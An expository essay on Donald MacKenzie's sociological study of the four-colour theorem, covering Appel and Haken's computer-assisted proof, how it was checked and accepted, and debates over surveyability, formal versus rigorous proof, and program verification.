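# Donald MacKenzie on the Four-Colour Theorem and Computer-Assisted Proof

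## MacKenzie's question and the proof he studied

Donald MacKenzie is a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh who has studied how mathematicians and computer scientists decide what counts as a proof. He asked how people come to know that something is proved when no one can check it. His best-known case is the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976, more than 120 years after the problem was first posed. Their proof was computer-assisted, meaning that it depended on steps carried out by a computer that nobody could hope to repeat with pencil and paper. Mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept it.

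MacKenzie's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a first-class degree in applied mathematics from Edinburgh in 1972, a doctorate on the history of statistical theory in Britain, and then a career in sociology at Edinburgh, where he has held a chair since 1992. Much of his other work concerns nuclear missile guidance and financial markets. From 1993 to 1995 he held a grant for "Studies in the Sociology of Proof" with Alan Bundy, an Edinburgh researcher in automated reasoning. In *Proof and the computer* (1996) he already distinguished formal proof from rigorous argument. "Slaying the Kraken" (1999) is his detailed history of the four-colour proof. The book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), which won the American Sociological Association's Merton Award, covers both that history and attempts to prove computer systems correct. "Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof" (2004, reprinted 2006) and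 "Computing and the Cultures of Proving" (2005) restate the argument more briefly.

He also interviewed the people involved, including Appel and Haken. The mathematical historian Robin Wilson took many of his quotations from those unpublished interviews. His *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016) gives the fullest account of how Appel and Haken worked.

### From a map to a graph

Francis Guthrie, a former mathematics student, raised the problem in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Thomas states in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that four colours suffice for every planar map of connected countries, if only countries that share a stretch of border, not just a point, must have different colours. A country in two separate pieces could border so many others that four colours would not be enough, and if meeting at a point counted, the slices of a pie would all need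 different colours.

Mathematicians usually turn the map into a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Each country becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two vertices whenever their countries share a border. The edges are drawn so that none cross. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there, which is also the number of neighbours it has.

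If the theorem is false, some graphs of this kind need five colours, and one of them has the fewest vertices. The proof shows that this smallest counterexample cannot exist. If it has a face (an area enclosed by edges) with more than three sides, we can add an edge across the face between two vertices that had no edge between them. The extra edge cannot make the graph easier to colour, and the number of vertices stays the same, so the new graph is still a smallest counterexample. We repeat this until every face, including the outer one, is a triangle, which makes the graph a triangulation. Because it is a smallest counterexample, removing any vertex leaves a graph that can be coloured with four colours.

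By Euler's formula, a connected graph in the plane with v vertices, e edges and f faces satisfies v − e + f = 2. In a triangulation each face has three edges and each edge borders two faces, so 3f = 2e. Putting f = 2e/3 into Euler's formula gives e = 3v − 6. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees of all the vertices add up to 2e, which is 6v − 12. Therefore

sum over all vertices of (6 − degree) = 6v − (6v − 12) = 12.

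A positive total needs at least one positive term, so some vertex has degree 5 or less.

### Kempe's argument and where it fails

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published what he took to be a proof. He removed a vertex u of degree 5 or less and coloured the rest of the graph with four colours. If u had three neighbours or fewer, a colour was free for u, so the whole graph had a four-colouring and was not a counterexample.

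If u has four neighbours, they may use up all four colours. Say that in order around u they are x1 (red), x2 (blue), x3 (green) and x4 (yellow). Start from x1 and collect every vertex that a path of red and green vertices can reach. This is a red–green chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves the colouring valid, because every vertex next to the chain but outside it is blue or yellow. There are now two cases:

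- If x3 is not in the chain, make the swap. The vertex x1 turns green, x3 stays green, and red is free for u.
- If x3 is in the chain, a red–green path runs from x1 to x3, and together with u it forms a closed loop with x2 on one side and x4 on the other. A blue–yellow path from x2 cannot cross that loop, so it never reaches x4. Swap blue and yellow on the chain containing x2. That vertex turns yellow, and blue is free for u.

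No smallest counterexample, then, has a vertex of degree 4. This part of Kempe's argument is sound.

With five neighbours and four colours, one colour must appear twice. Let the neighbours be v1 (red), v2 (blue), v3 (green), v4 (yellow) and v5 (blue). East Tennessee State University's lecture notes, *The Four-Colour Theorem*, give the clearest version of this argument. If v1 and v3 lie in different red–green chains, or v1 and v4 in different red–yellow chains, one swap frees red for u. In the hard case, a red–green path joins v1 to v3 and a red–yellow path joins v1 to v4. The first path separates v2 from v4, so Kempe swapped blue and yellow on v2's chain. The second separates v5 from v3, so he swapped blue and green on v5's chain. The neighbours should now be red, yellow, green, yellow and green, with blue free for u.

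Either swap is harmless by itself. But the two fences both contain red vertices and can cross at one of them. Near a crossing, the first swap may turn a yellow vertex blue while the second turns an adjacent green vertex blue, leaving an edge with blue at both ends. Percy Heawood showed this in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper, with a specific map on which the two swaps conflict. Four colours still suffice for that map, so it was a counterexample only to Kempe's method. Heawood also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

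### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Later mathematicians kept using Kempe's plan despite his mistake, and they named its parts. A configuration is a small arrangement of neighbouring regions (or vertices, in the graph) that may occur inside a larger map. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest map needing five colours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain.

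Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of vertices of degree 2, 3, 4 and 5, and he had reduced all but the last. Knowing only that a vertex has five neighbours gives too little information to work with, so the way forward was to replace that case with larger configurations that also fix the degrees of some surrounding vertices. Larger configurations offer more room for recolouring, but the list is longer because it has to cover all the possible surroundings of a vertex of degree 5.

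George Birkhoff showed in 1913 how to reduce a larger piece. His "diamond" consists of four vertices of degree 5, surrounded by a ring of six other vertices. When the diamond is removed and the rest of the graph is coloured, the ring can be coloured in 31 ways, not counting renamings of the colours. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after suitable Kempe swaps. The whole graph can therefore be coloured whenever the rest can, so the diamond is reducible.

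The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch came to believe in the 1940s that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed and that it would be very large. Haken, then a student, heard him lecture at Kiel in 1948 and remembered talk of about ten thousand cases. Heesch later found thousands of reducible configurations. He also invented a systematic way to prove that a set is unavoidable, which he published in 1969 and Haken named discharging.

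### Discharging

Each vertex starts with a charge of 6 minus its degree, so vertices of degree 5 have charge 1, those of degree 6 have 0, and those of degree 7 have −1. By the calculation from Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. Charge then moves between neighbours by a fixed rule that neither creates nor destroys any, so the total stays at 12 and some vertex must end with a positive charge. To prove a list unavoidable, mathematicians assume that a graph contains nothing on the list and show that the rule would then leave every vertex at zero or below, which contradicts the total of 12.

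Paul Wernicke's unavoidable set of 1904 is a small example. Degrees below 5 are already ruled out, so suppose every vertex has degree 5 or more. Wernicke proved that the triangulation must contain either two adjacent vertices of degree 5 or a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 6. Assume it contains neither, and let each vertex of degree 5 send one-fifth of a unit to each neighbour of degree 7 or more.

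All five neighbours of a degree-5 vertex now have degree 7 or more, so it gives away its whole unit and ends at 0. A vertex of degree 6 begins and ends at 0. A vertex of degree 7 starts at −1 and would need at least six neighbours of degree 5 to rise above zero. Two of those six would be consecutive among its seven neighbours, and consecutive neighbours in a triangulation are adjacent, which the assumption forbids. A vertex of degree d, with d at least 8, receives at most d/5, so it ends at or below 6 − 4d/5, which is at most −2/5. No vertex ends with a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12, so one of the two configurations must occur.

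Nobody had shown that Wernicke's two configurations were reducible, so the theorem did not follow. But a different rule produces a different list, and Appel and Haken looked for rules that would produce a list containing only reducible configurations.

### What people did and what the computer did

Haken planned to build the unavoidable set first and spend as little effort as possible on reducibility until he had it. Heesch had noticed that certain features, such as a vertex joined to four consecutive vertices of the surrounding ring, always seemed to prevent a reduction. Haken wanted a set whose members had none of these features, so that they would probably turn out to be reducible when tested by computer. Appel, an experienced programmer, joined him in 1972. At first they tested discharging rules on a computer and changed them about every two weeks. Late in 1975 the method needed structural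 changes, and they carried out the final version by hand instead of rewriting the program.

That final version had 487 rules and required them to examine about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged vertices by hand. Haken's daughter Dorothea helped for months with drafting and rereading. Appel's daughter Laurel then went through 700 pages of detailed working, found about 800 mistakes, most of them misprints, and corrected all but fifty herself. The published paper came with 450 pages of diagrams and explanations on microfiche. ETSU credits a computer search with generating the configurations. Wilson, who had the interviews to draw on, describes the final set as the Hakens' manual construction, with the computer testing awkward configurations as they turned up. By his account, which is more detailed, the proof of unavoidability was human work, although the computer had helped to find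 the method.

The computer was indispensable for testing reducibility. The test is Birkhoff's on a larger scale. It checks whether each possible colouring of the ring extends into the configuration, directly or after Kempe swaps. Heesch called a configuration D-reducible if every ring colouring passes. If some fail, the configuration may still be C-reducible, which means that replacing it with something smaller limits the ring colourings that can arise, and all of those pass. John Koch, a graduate student, devised an efficient test for C-reducibility, which Appel extended to larger rings.

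Each additional vertex in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings, because it can take any of the three colours that the vertex before it does not have. A ring of six has 31 colourings, a ring of fourteen has 199,291, and a ring of eighteen has more than 16 million. Heesch's 1970 discharging experiment had left some 8,900 configurations, with rings of up to eighteen vertices. Appel and Haken estimated that a thousand configurations with eighteen-vertex rings would take a fast computer about eleven years. Their improved discharging rules kept every ring to fourteen or fewer vertices, which made the computation feasible.

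It still took about 1,200 hours of computer time. They allowed each configuration ninety minutes on one IBM machine or thirty on a faster one, and replaced any that ran over the limit. They estimated that a person working forty hours a week would need about five years to check the output for a single difficult configuration. Better organisation could not have made the work feasible by hand, because Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin had constructed a map with no reducible configuration of ring size 11 or less. Any proof on this plan therefore has to deal with at least one ring of size 12 or more, and a ring of size 12 has 22,144 colourings.

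### Which count belongs to which proof

Published accounts disagree about the number of configurations, mostly because the list changed. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) and *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* (Rutherford, 2026) both give 1,936, the figure in the preprint that Appel and Haken sent out in July 1976. Before publication, Appel and Haken removed repeats and configurations that contained others on the list. Later mathematicians produced new proofs with their own lists, including Steinberger (2009) in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*.

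| Version | Configurations | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, preprint, July 1976 | 1,936 | First complete list |
| Appel, Haken and Koch, published December 1977 | 1,482 | Superfluous configurations removed |
| Appel and Haken, later revision | 1,405 | Further pruning |
| Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, 1997 | 633 | New proof with 32 discharging rules |
| Steinberger, 2009 | 2,822 | New proof using D-reducible configurations only |

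MacKenzie's figure of over 1,400 graphs fits the published version. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives the number as 1,834 for the 1976 proof without naming a draft. That figure lies between the preprint's count and the published one, so it probably dates from a stage of the pruning, though Wilson's history has no record of such a stage.

A shorter list of configurations does not necessarily take less work to check. Appel saw no point in replacing twelve configurations that took the computer five minutes with a single one that took two hours.

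## How a proof nobody could check came to be accepted

No one can work through the reducibility tests by hand, whichever list of configurations is used. The proof therefore lacks what philosophers call surveyability, which requires that a person can read a proof through, grasp it and check it. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, make this more exact with a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can verify every step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why the steps together prove the theorem. In their view, Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, because a reader can grasp the rules for generating and testing the cases, but parts of it are not locally surveyable.

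Critics made three complaints. Some feared that the computation contained an error. Some held that a result that depends on a machine run is empirical, like a laboratory finding, and so not mathematics in the old sense. Others accepted the result but said that it didn't help them understand why four colours are enough. A better check of the computation would address the fear of error but would not provide that understanding.

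### The fear of error

An earlier computer result on the same problem had turned out to be wrong. Yoshio Shimamoto directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where Heesch and his programmer Karl Dürre were testing configurations. Shimamoto showed that the theorem would follow if he could find a single D-reducible configuration with certain other properties. On 30 September 1971 he found a candidate, later known as the horseshoe, with a ring of fourteen vertices. Heesch and Haken were both visiting, and Heesch recognised it from his list of D-reducible configurations. Shimamoto asked for a recheck, but Haken talked about the result at Princeton and rumours of a proof spread. According to Wilson, the recheck ran for twenty-six hours over a weekend and showed that the horseshoe was not D-reducible.

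MacKenzie tells this story in *Mechanizing Proof*. Groce's review of the book mentions a hardware fault and a different, buggy version of the program as possible reasons the runs disagreed. In either case, a computer had given the wrong answer to the one question the proof depended on, and only a second run exposed the error.

In the summer of 1976, Haken came to think that having nearly two thousand configurations made the proof less vulnerable to the same failure, not more. Appel was due to leave for France in late July, which gave the two families about five weeks to check everything. Wilson once wrote that five of their children helped. Andrew Appel, in *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017*, puts his own contribution at "none" and corrects the number to two, his sister Laurel and Dorothea Haken.

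Haken described the checking in an interview for MacKenzie's research, and *Kenneth and Laurel Appel, In Memoriam* quotes the passage from *Mechanizing Proof*. Laurel, who was thirteen, worked on it for a month. Haken recalled that she could correct 650 of her 800 or so mistakes herself, since they were things like a wrong number. Fifty configurations were missing and had to go back to the computer, which may be the source of Wilson's figure of all but fifty. Appel tested those fifty over the 4 July weekend, and twelve failed. Haken spent a day replacing the twelve with about twenty others. Two of these failed, and dealing with them took another day. He counted five days of repairs in all and spoke of the proof's "incredible stability".

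He reasoned that in a fragile proof some of those 800 mistakes would have brought down other parts of the argument. Here, every one could be repaired locally. Consistent with this, twelve failures led to about twenty replacements and only two new failures, so one round of repair left a sixth as many problems as before. If each failure had produced more than one new failure on average, the repairs would never have ended. In a letter quoted in the memorial, Andrew Appel explained that good configurations were so plentiful that three or four could always replace a bad one. Shimamoto, by contrast, had no replacement for the horseshoe. The same memorial describes a 300-page proof in another field that collapsed because of one wrong inequality sign.

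Haken's inference is limited because the quick repairs, though good evidence that a correct list existed close to the printed one, are weaker evidence that the printed list was correct, and a proof needs a particular list. The repairs also could not reveal a fault common to all the tests. Appel used the same reducibility methods on the replacements as on the originals, so a program that wrongly passed some type of configuration would have passed bad replacements too, and the proof would have looked just as stable. Nor do the mistakes one reader found in a month's work show how many she missed.

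Independent specialists offered some protection against an error common to all the checks. The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* sent the reducibility part of the proof to Frank Allaire, who had better reducibility methods than Appel and Haken and was close to a proof of his own. Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part, and Appel spent much of his stay in France going through it with him step by step. Heesch, though distressed at losing the race, sent Haken his own list of 2,669 reducible configurations with supporting data.

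The support of William Tutte, a leading graph theorist, also mattered. He had found an error in an earlier, well-publicised proof, and two years before the announcement he had written that the method was very unlikely to work. He now welcomed the result with a verse comparing it to the slaying of the Kraken, a sea monster from Norwegian legend. MacKenzie took the title of his 1999 paper from this verse.

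Mathematicians have accepted similar risks elsewhere. Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* describes how specialists on the enormous classification of finite simple groups came to tolerate "local errors" that did not endanger the main result. Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the underlying plan was robust.

### Distrust of the hand calculations

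Paulson recalls that people worried about errors in the code while nobody seemed bothered about the part done by hand, but a story Kenneth Appel told for MacKenzie's research suggests that some people were. Haken's son Armin, then a graduate student at Berkeley, lectured on the proof there in 1977. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe a proof that contained 700 pages of hand calculations. This division by age seems too neat, and nobody surveyed the audience. But the younger listeners had a point, because the error that later caused the most trouble was in the hand-checked part.

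Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, found the mistake in the early 1980s. In the year he had for his master's thesis, he verified about 40 percent of the discharging paper, the most thorough check Thomas knew of in 1998. Haken needed two weeks to correct it, longer than all the repairs of 1976. By then a rumour had spread that the proof contained a major error.

The editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to respond. In "The four color proof suffices" (1986), they traced the rumour to a misreading of Schmidt's results and set out a routine for correcting errors of this kind. They also admitted that few mathematicians had read their papers in detail. A reader had to get through 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 microfiche pages of individual verifications. Their 1989 book corrected the known errors and printed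 the microfiche material.

Appel thought the computer part of the proof was the easier part to trust. Secco and Pereira quote him arguing in 1984 that a doubtful reader could write their own program, enter the inputs and compare the results. He called this an "easily replicable proof". The main remaining risk was that both people had misread the same input, which worried him less than the difficulty of doing such work by hand. The computer scientist John McCarthy went further in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), writing that a more convincing proof would need more use of the computer. He proposed a single run of a program that had itself been proved correct.

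In 1994, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify Appel and Haken's proof and, by Wilson's account, gave up after a week. The discharging argument, which was meant to be checked by hand, troubled them more than the use of a computer. A person could in principle check it, but as far as Thomas knew, no independent reader had checked all of it. They spent a year writing their own proof, which appeared in 1997.

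It follows the same plan with far fewer configurations and discharging rules. It is simpler partly because the team confirmed a conjecture of Heesch's that a reducible configuration always lies within two steps of a vertex that still has positive charge after discharging. This let them avoid some awkward questions about how larger configurations fit into a map.

They also used a computer for the discharging argument. Thomas told sceptical readers that they could either write their own programs for the two computer-checked results or download and inspect the team's programs. The new proof was still not locally surveyable, but the whole computation took only a few hours on a home computer, and by 1998 others had independently verified the proof, including the computer part. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, suggests that the controversy may have died down with the 1989 book and this proof, though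 he later used a proof checker to verify the theorem.

### Whether a computer run is an experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko took the objection in a different direction in 1979. He was willing to believe the theorem, and asked what kind of knowledge it was. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument in four steps:

1. A traditional proof convinces people, they can survey it, and they could in principle turn it into a formal proof.
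2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because checking the calculations would take more than a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians therefore have to trust the computer, and that trust rests on a complex set of empirical facts. Using the computer brings an experiment into the proof.
4. The four-colour theorem is thus the first mathematical proposition that people know a posteriori (from experience) and not a priori (by reasoning alone). Mathematics is now open to experimental error, and the concept of proof has to change.

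If Tymoczko was right, mathematicians could no longer claim that mathematics relies only on proofs, has no empirical content, or is more certain than any natural science.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that if a good mathematician produces an argument too complex for a reader to follow, it does not become a proof in a new sense of the word. Similarly, in his view, worries about a computer's mistakes concern whether the proof is correct and do not change the meaning of "proof".

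Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computation has an empirical element but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a long calculation has to believe that they made no arithmetical slips and read the result correctly. This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it also applies to the work Appel and Haken did by hand. Nobody could know that the 10,000 neighbourhoods were correct without trusting that a few exhausted people had paid attention. Similarly, Hersh (2006) argues in *18 Unconventional Essays on the Nature of Mathematics* that at any time there must be some longest proof that mathematicians can completely check, and someone could submit a longer one without using a computer.

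Tymoczko's third step also depends on how much of the computer's work people have to trust. A large, unreliable program can search for a proof and write out each step, and a small, fixed program can then check the steps. Errors in the search program no longer matter, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. Reasoning that a person verifies also depends on memory and attention, but philosophers do not usually call its conclusions empirical for that reason. This argument does not justify trusting the 1976 computation, because no computer had printed out a complete proof of reducibility. But it does show that people can accept a proof too long for them to survey without having to trust a mass of specially written code.

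Other philosophers questioned whether "experiment" was the right word. Stuart Shanker thought it was, and concluded that Appel and Haken had found only an empirical solution and had not proved a theorem. Secco and Pereira answer that the program's description gives a rule for the calculation, and that a person or machine following the rule is calculating. They draw on Shelley Stillwell's observation that repeating an experiment may give a different result, whereas repeating a calculation must give the same one. The people at Brookhaven treated the horseshoe result this way. When the two runs disagreed, they concluded that one was wrong, not that the horseshoe had stopped being reducible.

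Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem only a posteriori, but he thought that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Tymoczko had treated the loss of a priori knowledge and the loss of certainty as part of the same problem, whereas Prawitz held that the first does not lead to the second. Swart (1980), a mathematician who had worked with Allaire on reducibility, preferred to call all mathematical truths a priori however people reach them, and proposed a category between conjecture and theorem. Philosophers still disagree about whether unsurveyable computer calculations can be a priori proofs. Mark McEvoy has defended the view that they can, and *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that his defence fails.

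### The lack of understanding

At the joint summer meeting of the American mathematical societies in Toronto in 1976, Haken presented the proof to a packed hall. Donald Albers expected an ovation but heard polite applause. Some of the mathematicians he spoke to hoped for an error in the printouts, and others for a much shorter proof. The mathematician Ian Stewart later complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". The proof showed that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, but he could find no reason in it why such a set should exist.

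One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, since there was no credit in being second, and so a decent proof might never come. This complaint makes sense only if they had solved the problem, so he was objecting to how they had solved it.

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), in a passage that jasonhong quotes on Hacker News, the topologist William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. It reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", beyond the knowledge that the theorem is true. MacKenzie, in his essay in Hersh's anthology, says instead that the proof was controversial because people could not check it in detail. The rumours of the 1980s and the trouble that Robertson's team took suggest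 that doubts about correctness were real, and Thurston plays them down too much. But he was right that the desire for understanding would last longer than those doubts.

Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer. Haken had always been comfortable with laborious methods. In an interview for MacKenzie's study, he called himself "an outsider and engineer" when explaining why mathematicians had been sceptical of his early work. MacKenzie writes that Haken was educated essentially by one teacher, with almost no books and little study of modern higher mathematics. Haken connected his elementary style to this training, which may help explain why he persisted with thousands of cases when others wanted a more general idea.

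Swart replied more bluntly to the demand for an explanation. He argued that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, then neither does any other proof by exhaustion. Every such proof first shows that the theorem holds if every case on a list has some property, then shows that the list is complete, and then tests the cases. The list may be short enough to test in one's head or long enough to need a computer. Swart may well be right, but his argument doesn't give Stewart the insight he wanted.

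Links to other parts of mathematics have not yet explained why the theorem is true either. Thomas describes one such link, found by Louis Kauffman, to the cross product of vectors in three dimensions. Two ways of bracketing the same long cross product usually give different answers. Kauffman showed that for any two bracketings, one can assign the three standard unit vectors i, j and k to the variables so that both give the same nonzero answer. This statement is equivalent to the four-colour theorem, but Kauffman proved it from that theorem, so it gives no independent reason why four colours suffice.

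In September 2026, fifty years after the proof, Cook wrote that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true, but that there has never been a proof that a person could read to understand why. He thought there might never be one.

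## Two standards of proof and the claim that acceptance is negotiated

In "Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof", reprinted in Hersh's anthology, MacKenzie argues that our culture has two ideals of proof. Critics of the 1976 proof wanted an argument that a person could read. Logicians have a different standard, and nearly all published mathematics falls short of it. MacKenzie quotes the logician Peter Nidditch, who wrote in 1957 that the whole literature of mathematics did not contain one proof that was valid in the logical sense.

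### Formal proof and rigorous argument

A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulae, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A program can check it, and so can a person who does not understand what the formulae mean. A rigorous argument is an argument that mathematicians or other relevant specialists accept as a proof although it is not a formal proof. MacKenzie took the phrase "rigorous argument" from a British defence procurement standard because the more common term, "informal proof", makes such arguments sound inferior. Euclid's proofs and almost all the proofs in modern journals are rigorous arguments.

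A rigorous argument for the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this. An even number of chairs can be arranged in pairs. If we put two such groups together, every chair is still in a pair, so the total is even.

In a formal proof, we write the two even numbers as m + m and n + n. The two axioms are regrouping, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), and swapping, x + y = y + x. The rules let us put any expression in place of a letter in an axiom, and replace an expression with one that an axiom makes equal to it.

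1. (m + m) + (n + n) = m + (m + (n + n)), by regrouping.
2. (m + m) + (n + n) = m + ((m + n) + n), from line 1 by regrouping.
3. (m + m) + (n + n) = m + (n + (m + n)), from line 2 by swapping.
4. (m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n), from line 3 by regrouping.

The last line shows that the sum is a number added to itself, which is what "even" means. A program would need more lines to define "even" and record each substitution. These four lines don't depend on what the plus sign stands for. Multiplication obeys the same two axioms, so if we read the sign as multiplication, the same lines prove that the product of two squares is a square, which the argument about chairs does not.

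MacKenzie thinks each kind of proof has virtues the other lacks. Formal proofs avoid hidden appeals to intuition, which can mislead, and can be checked by machine. He considers this a great advantage for proofs about computer systems, which are long and intricate but not deep, and whose designers badly want them to succeed. Rigorous arguments are usually much shorter and easier to survey. They can convince a reader that the result must be true, and a misprint seldom matters, because the reader follows the overall structure. Other mathematicians can also reuse or improve that structure.

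The 1976 proof was not a formal proof, since much of it was prose and hand calculation and the programs printed no derivations. Specialists came to accept it, so by MacKenzie's definition it was a rigorous argument, but nobody could survey it. He allows for such cases by saying only that rigorous arguments are typically surveyable, and by noting that parts of some can be reduced to calculation. Still, people were arguing about how the 1976 proof differed from an ordinary journal proof, and his two categories do not separate the two.

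The claim that acceptance is negotiated also risks being circular. If a rigorous argument is defined as one that specialists accept, then their acceptance trivially decides which arguments are rigorous. To say something substantial, MacKenzie has to show how specialists decide and how much freedom they have.

### The case for negotiation

His essays contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

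1. The forms of argument that mathematicians accept as proofs have changed over time.
2. Specialists working at the same time also disagree about which forms to accept.
3. No proof can settle such a disagreement, because choosing a standard of proof takes judgement.
4. Communities therefore settle collectively what counts as a proof.

MacKenzie's historical evidence includes infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus. To find how fast x² grows, an eighteenth-century mathematician would increase x by an infinitesimal dx. The square then grows by 2x·dx + dx². Dividing by dx gives 2x + dx, and dropping the negligible dx leaves 2x. This argument treats dx as nonzero when dividing by it and as zero afterwards. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of his essays, cites the historian Judith Grabiner on how Augustin-Louis Cauchy and other nineteenth-century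 mathematicians rejected arguments that had satisfied their predecessors. Their standard of proof was different, but they kept the theorem that x² grows at the rate 2x.

In the early twentieth century, mathematicians disagreed about the law of the excluded middle, which holds that either a statement or its negation is true. A standard example of its use is the proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a to the power b is rational. Let c be √2 to the power √2. If c is rational, take a and b both to be √2. If c is irrational, take a = c and b = √2, and then a to the power b is √2 squared, which is 2. Either way such numbers exist, but we don't learn which pair works. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer refused to use the law in proofs about infinite sets, while David Hilbert, the leading advocate of formal methods, saw nothing wrong with it.

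Logicians also disagree about whether a contradiction implies every statement. The usual argument that it does starts by supposing that p and not-p are both true. From p it follows that p or q is true, whatever q may be. Since not-p rules out p, q must be true. Anyone who finds it absurd that a contradiction should prove an unrelated statement has to reject one of these steps, and some logicians do, though each step looks harmless.

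These disagreements now cause less trouble than MacKenzie's argument might suggest. Most of the specialists he interviewed chose a logic as they would choose a tool. One of them called including the excluded middle in his theorem prover (a program that finds proofs) "a marketing decision". A mathematician who avoids the law can also agree that the argument about √2 is correct by the rules of someone who uses it. The two disagree about which rules to adopt, which is a much narrower disagreement than one about what follows from them.

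MacKenzie found the same pattern in computer arithmetic. Around 1980, a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had to decide what computers should do with results too small to store in the normal way. The Digital Equipment Corporation's machines replaced such results with zero. William Kahan, Jerome Coonen and Harold Stone proposed storing them with fewer digits. If X is the smallest number the machine can store normally and Y is one and a half times as large, ordinary arithmetic gives (Y − X) + X = Y. Digital's method turns Y − X into zero, so it returns X, while the rival method returns Y. But the rival method was more complicated, and multiplying one of its shortened numbers could produce a very inaccurate result.

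The committee could not use ordinary arithmetic to decide the question, because any machine with limited storage has to depart from it somewhere. The Kahan proposal won the two-thirds majority it needed and became a standard in 1985. MacKenzie suggests that the companies' interests and the location of most meetings near San Francisco may have affected the outcome. This is good evidence for his third step, but even here the engineers did not have to negotiate what either method would return for a given X and Y.

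### Bloor's strong programme

The sociologist David Bloor, a colleague of MacKenzie's at Edinburgh, supplied the theory behind this work. Sociologists had tended to look for social causes only for false or ideological beliefs. In 1973 Bloor proposed a "strong programme" that would explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. MacKenzie quotes his example of the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier. Priestley said that a burning object gives off a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier said that it takes in oxygen. Both men watched the same things burn, so what they saw cannot by itself explain why they described it differently.

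A sociologist following Bloor would give the same kind of explanation for why mathematicians believed Kempe for eleven years and why they now believe Appel and Haken. That Kempe was wrong and the others were right is not enough of an explanation, because the people who accepted Kempe's proof in 1880 did not know about its flaw. The explanation has to include who read each proof, how closely they read it and how much they trusted its author. The mathematics is still one of the causes. Heawood's map changed people's minds because the two colour swaps conflict on it.

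Mathematics is a hard case for this approach, since people usually regard 2 + 2 = 4 as certain in a way that no scientific theory is. In *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), Bloor used the history of Euler's formula for solids (vertices − edges + faces = 2), which the philosopher Imre Lakatos had studied. A cube with a cubical hollow inside has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4 instead of 2. Mathematicians could say that this object is not a proper polyhedron, restrict the theorem, or look for the step in the proof that fails. Bloor used a theory from the anthropologist Mary Douglas to argue that one should be able to predict the social circumstances behind each response. MacKenzie's more modest thesis requires only that the mathematicians had a choice that the existing proof did not settle.

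### The attack on program verification

Meanwhile, computer scientists had begun to argue about proof for practical reasons. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that a model of a program or chip matches its specification, an exact statement of what the system should do. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this effort was "bound to fail" because, they argued, it rested on a mistaken idea of how mathematicians come to believe theorems.

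In their account, a proof begins as a message to colleagues. If it interests them, the author writes it up and referees read it. Other mathematicians then restate the theorem in their own terms, generalise it, use it and connect it with other fields, and their confidence grows at each stage. Kempe's proof was one of their examples of how errors come to light, since another mathematician found the flaw. They argued that verifications of programs are so long and tedious that nobody will discuss them in this way, so a reader must believe them blindly or not at all.

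They also described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese withdrew to reconsider. The story shows how far mathematicians rely on each other when calculations are long. But both groups knew from the start that at least one proof was wrong, however many people believed it, and a checker that tested every step might have found the error that both teams of experts missed.

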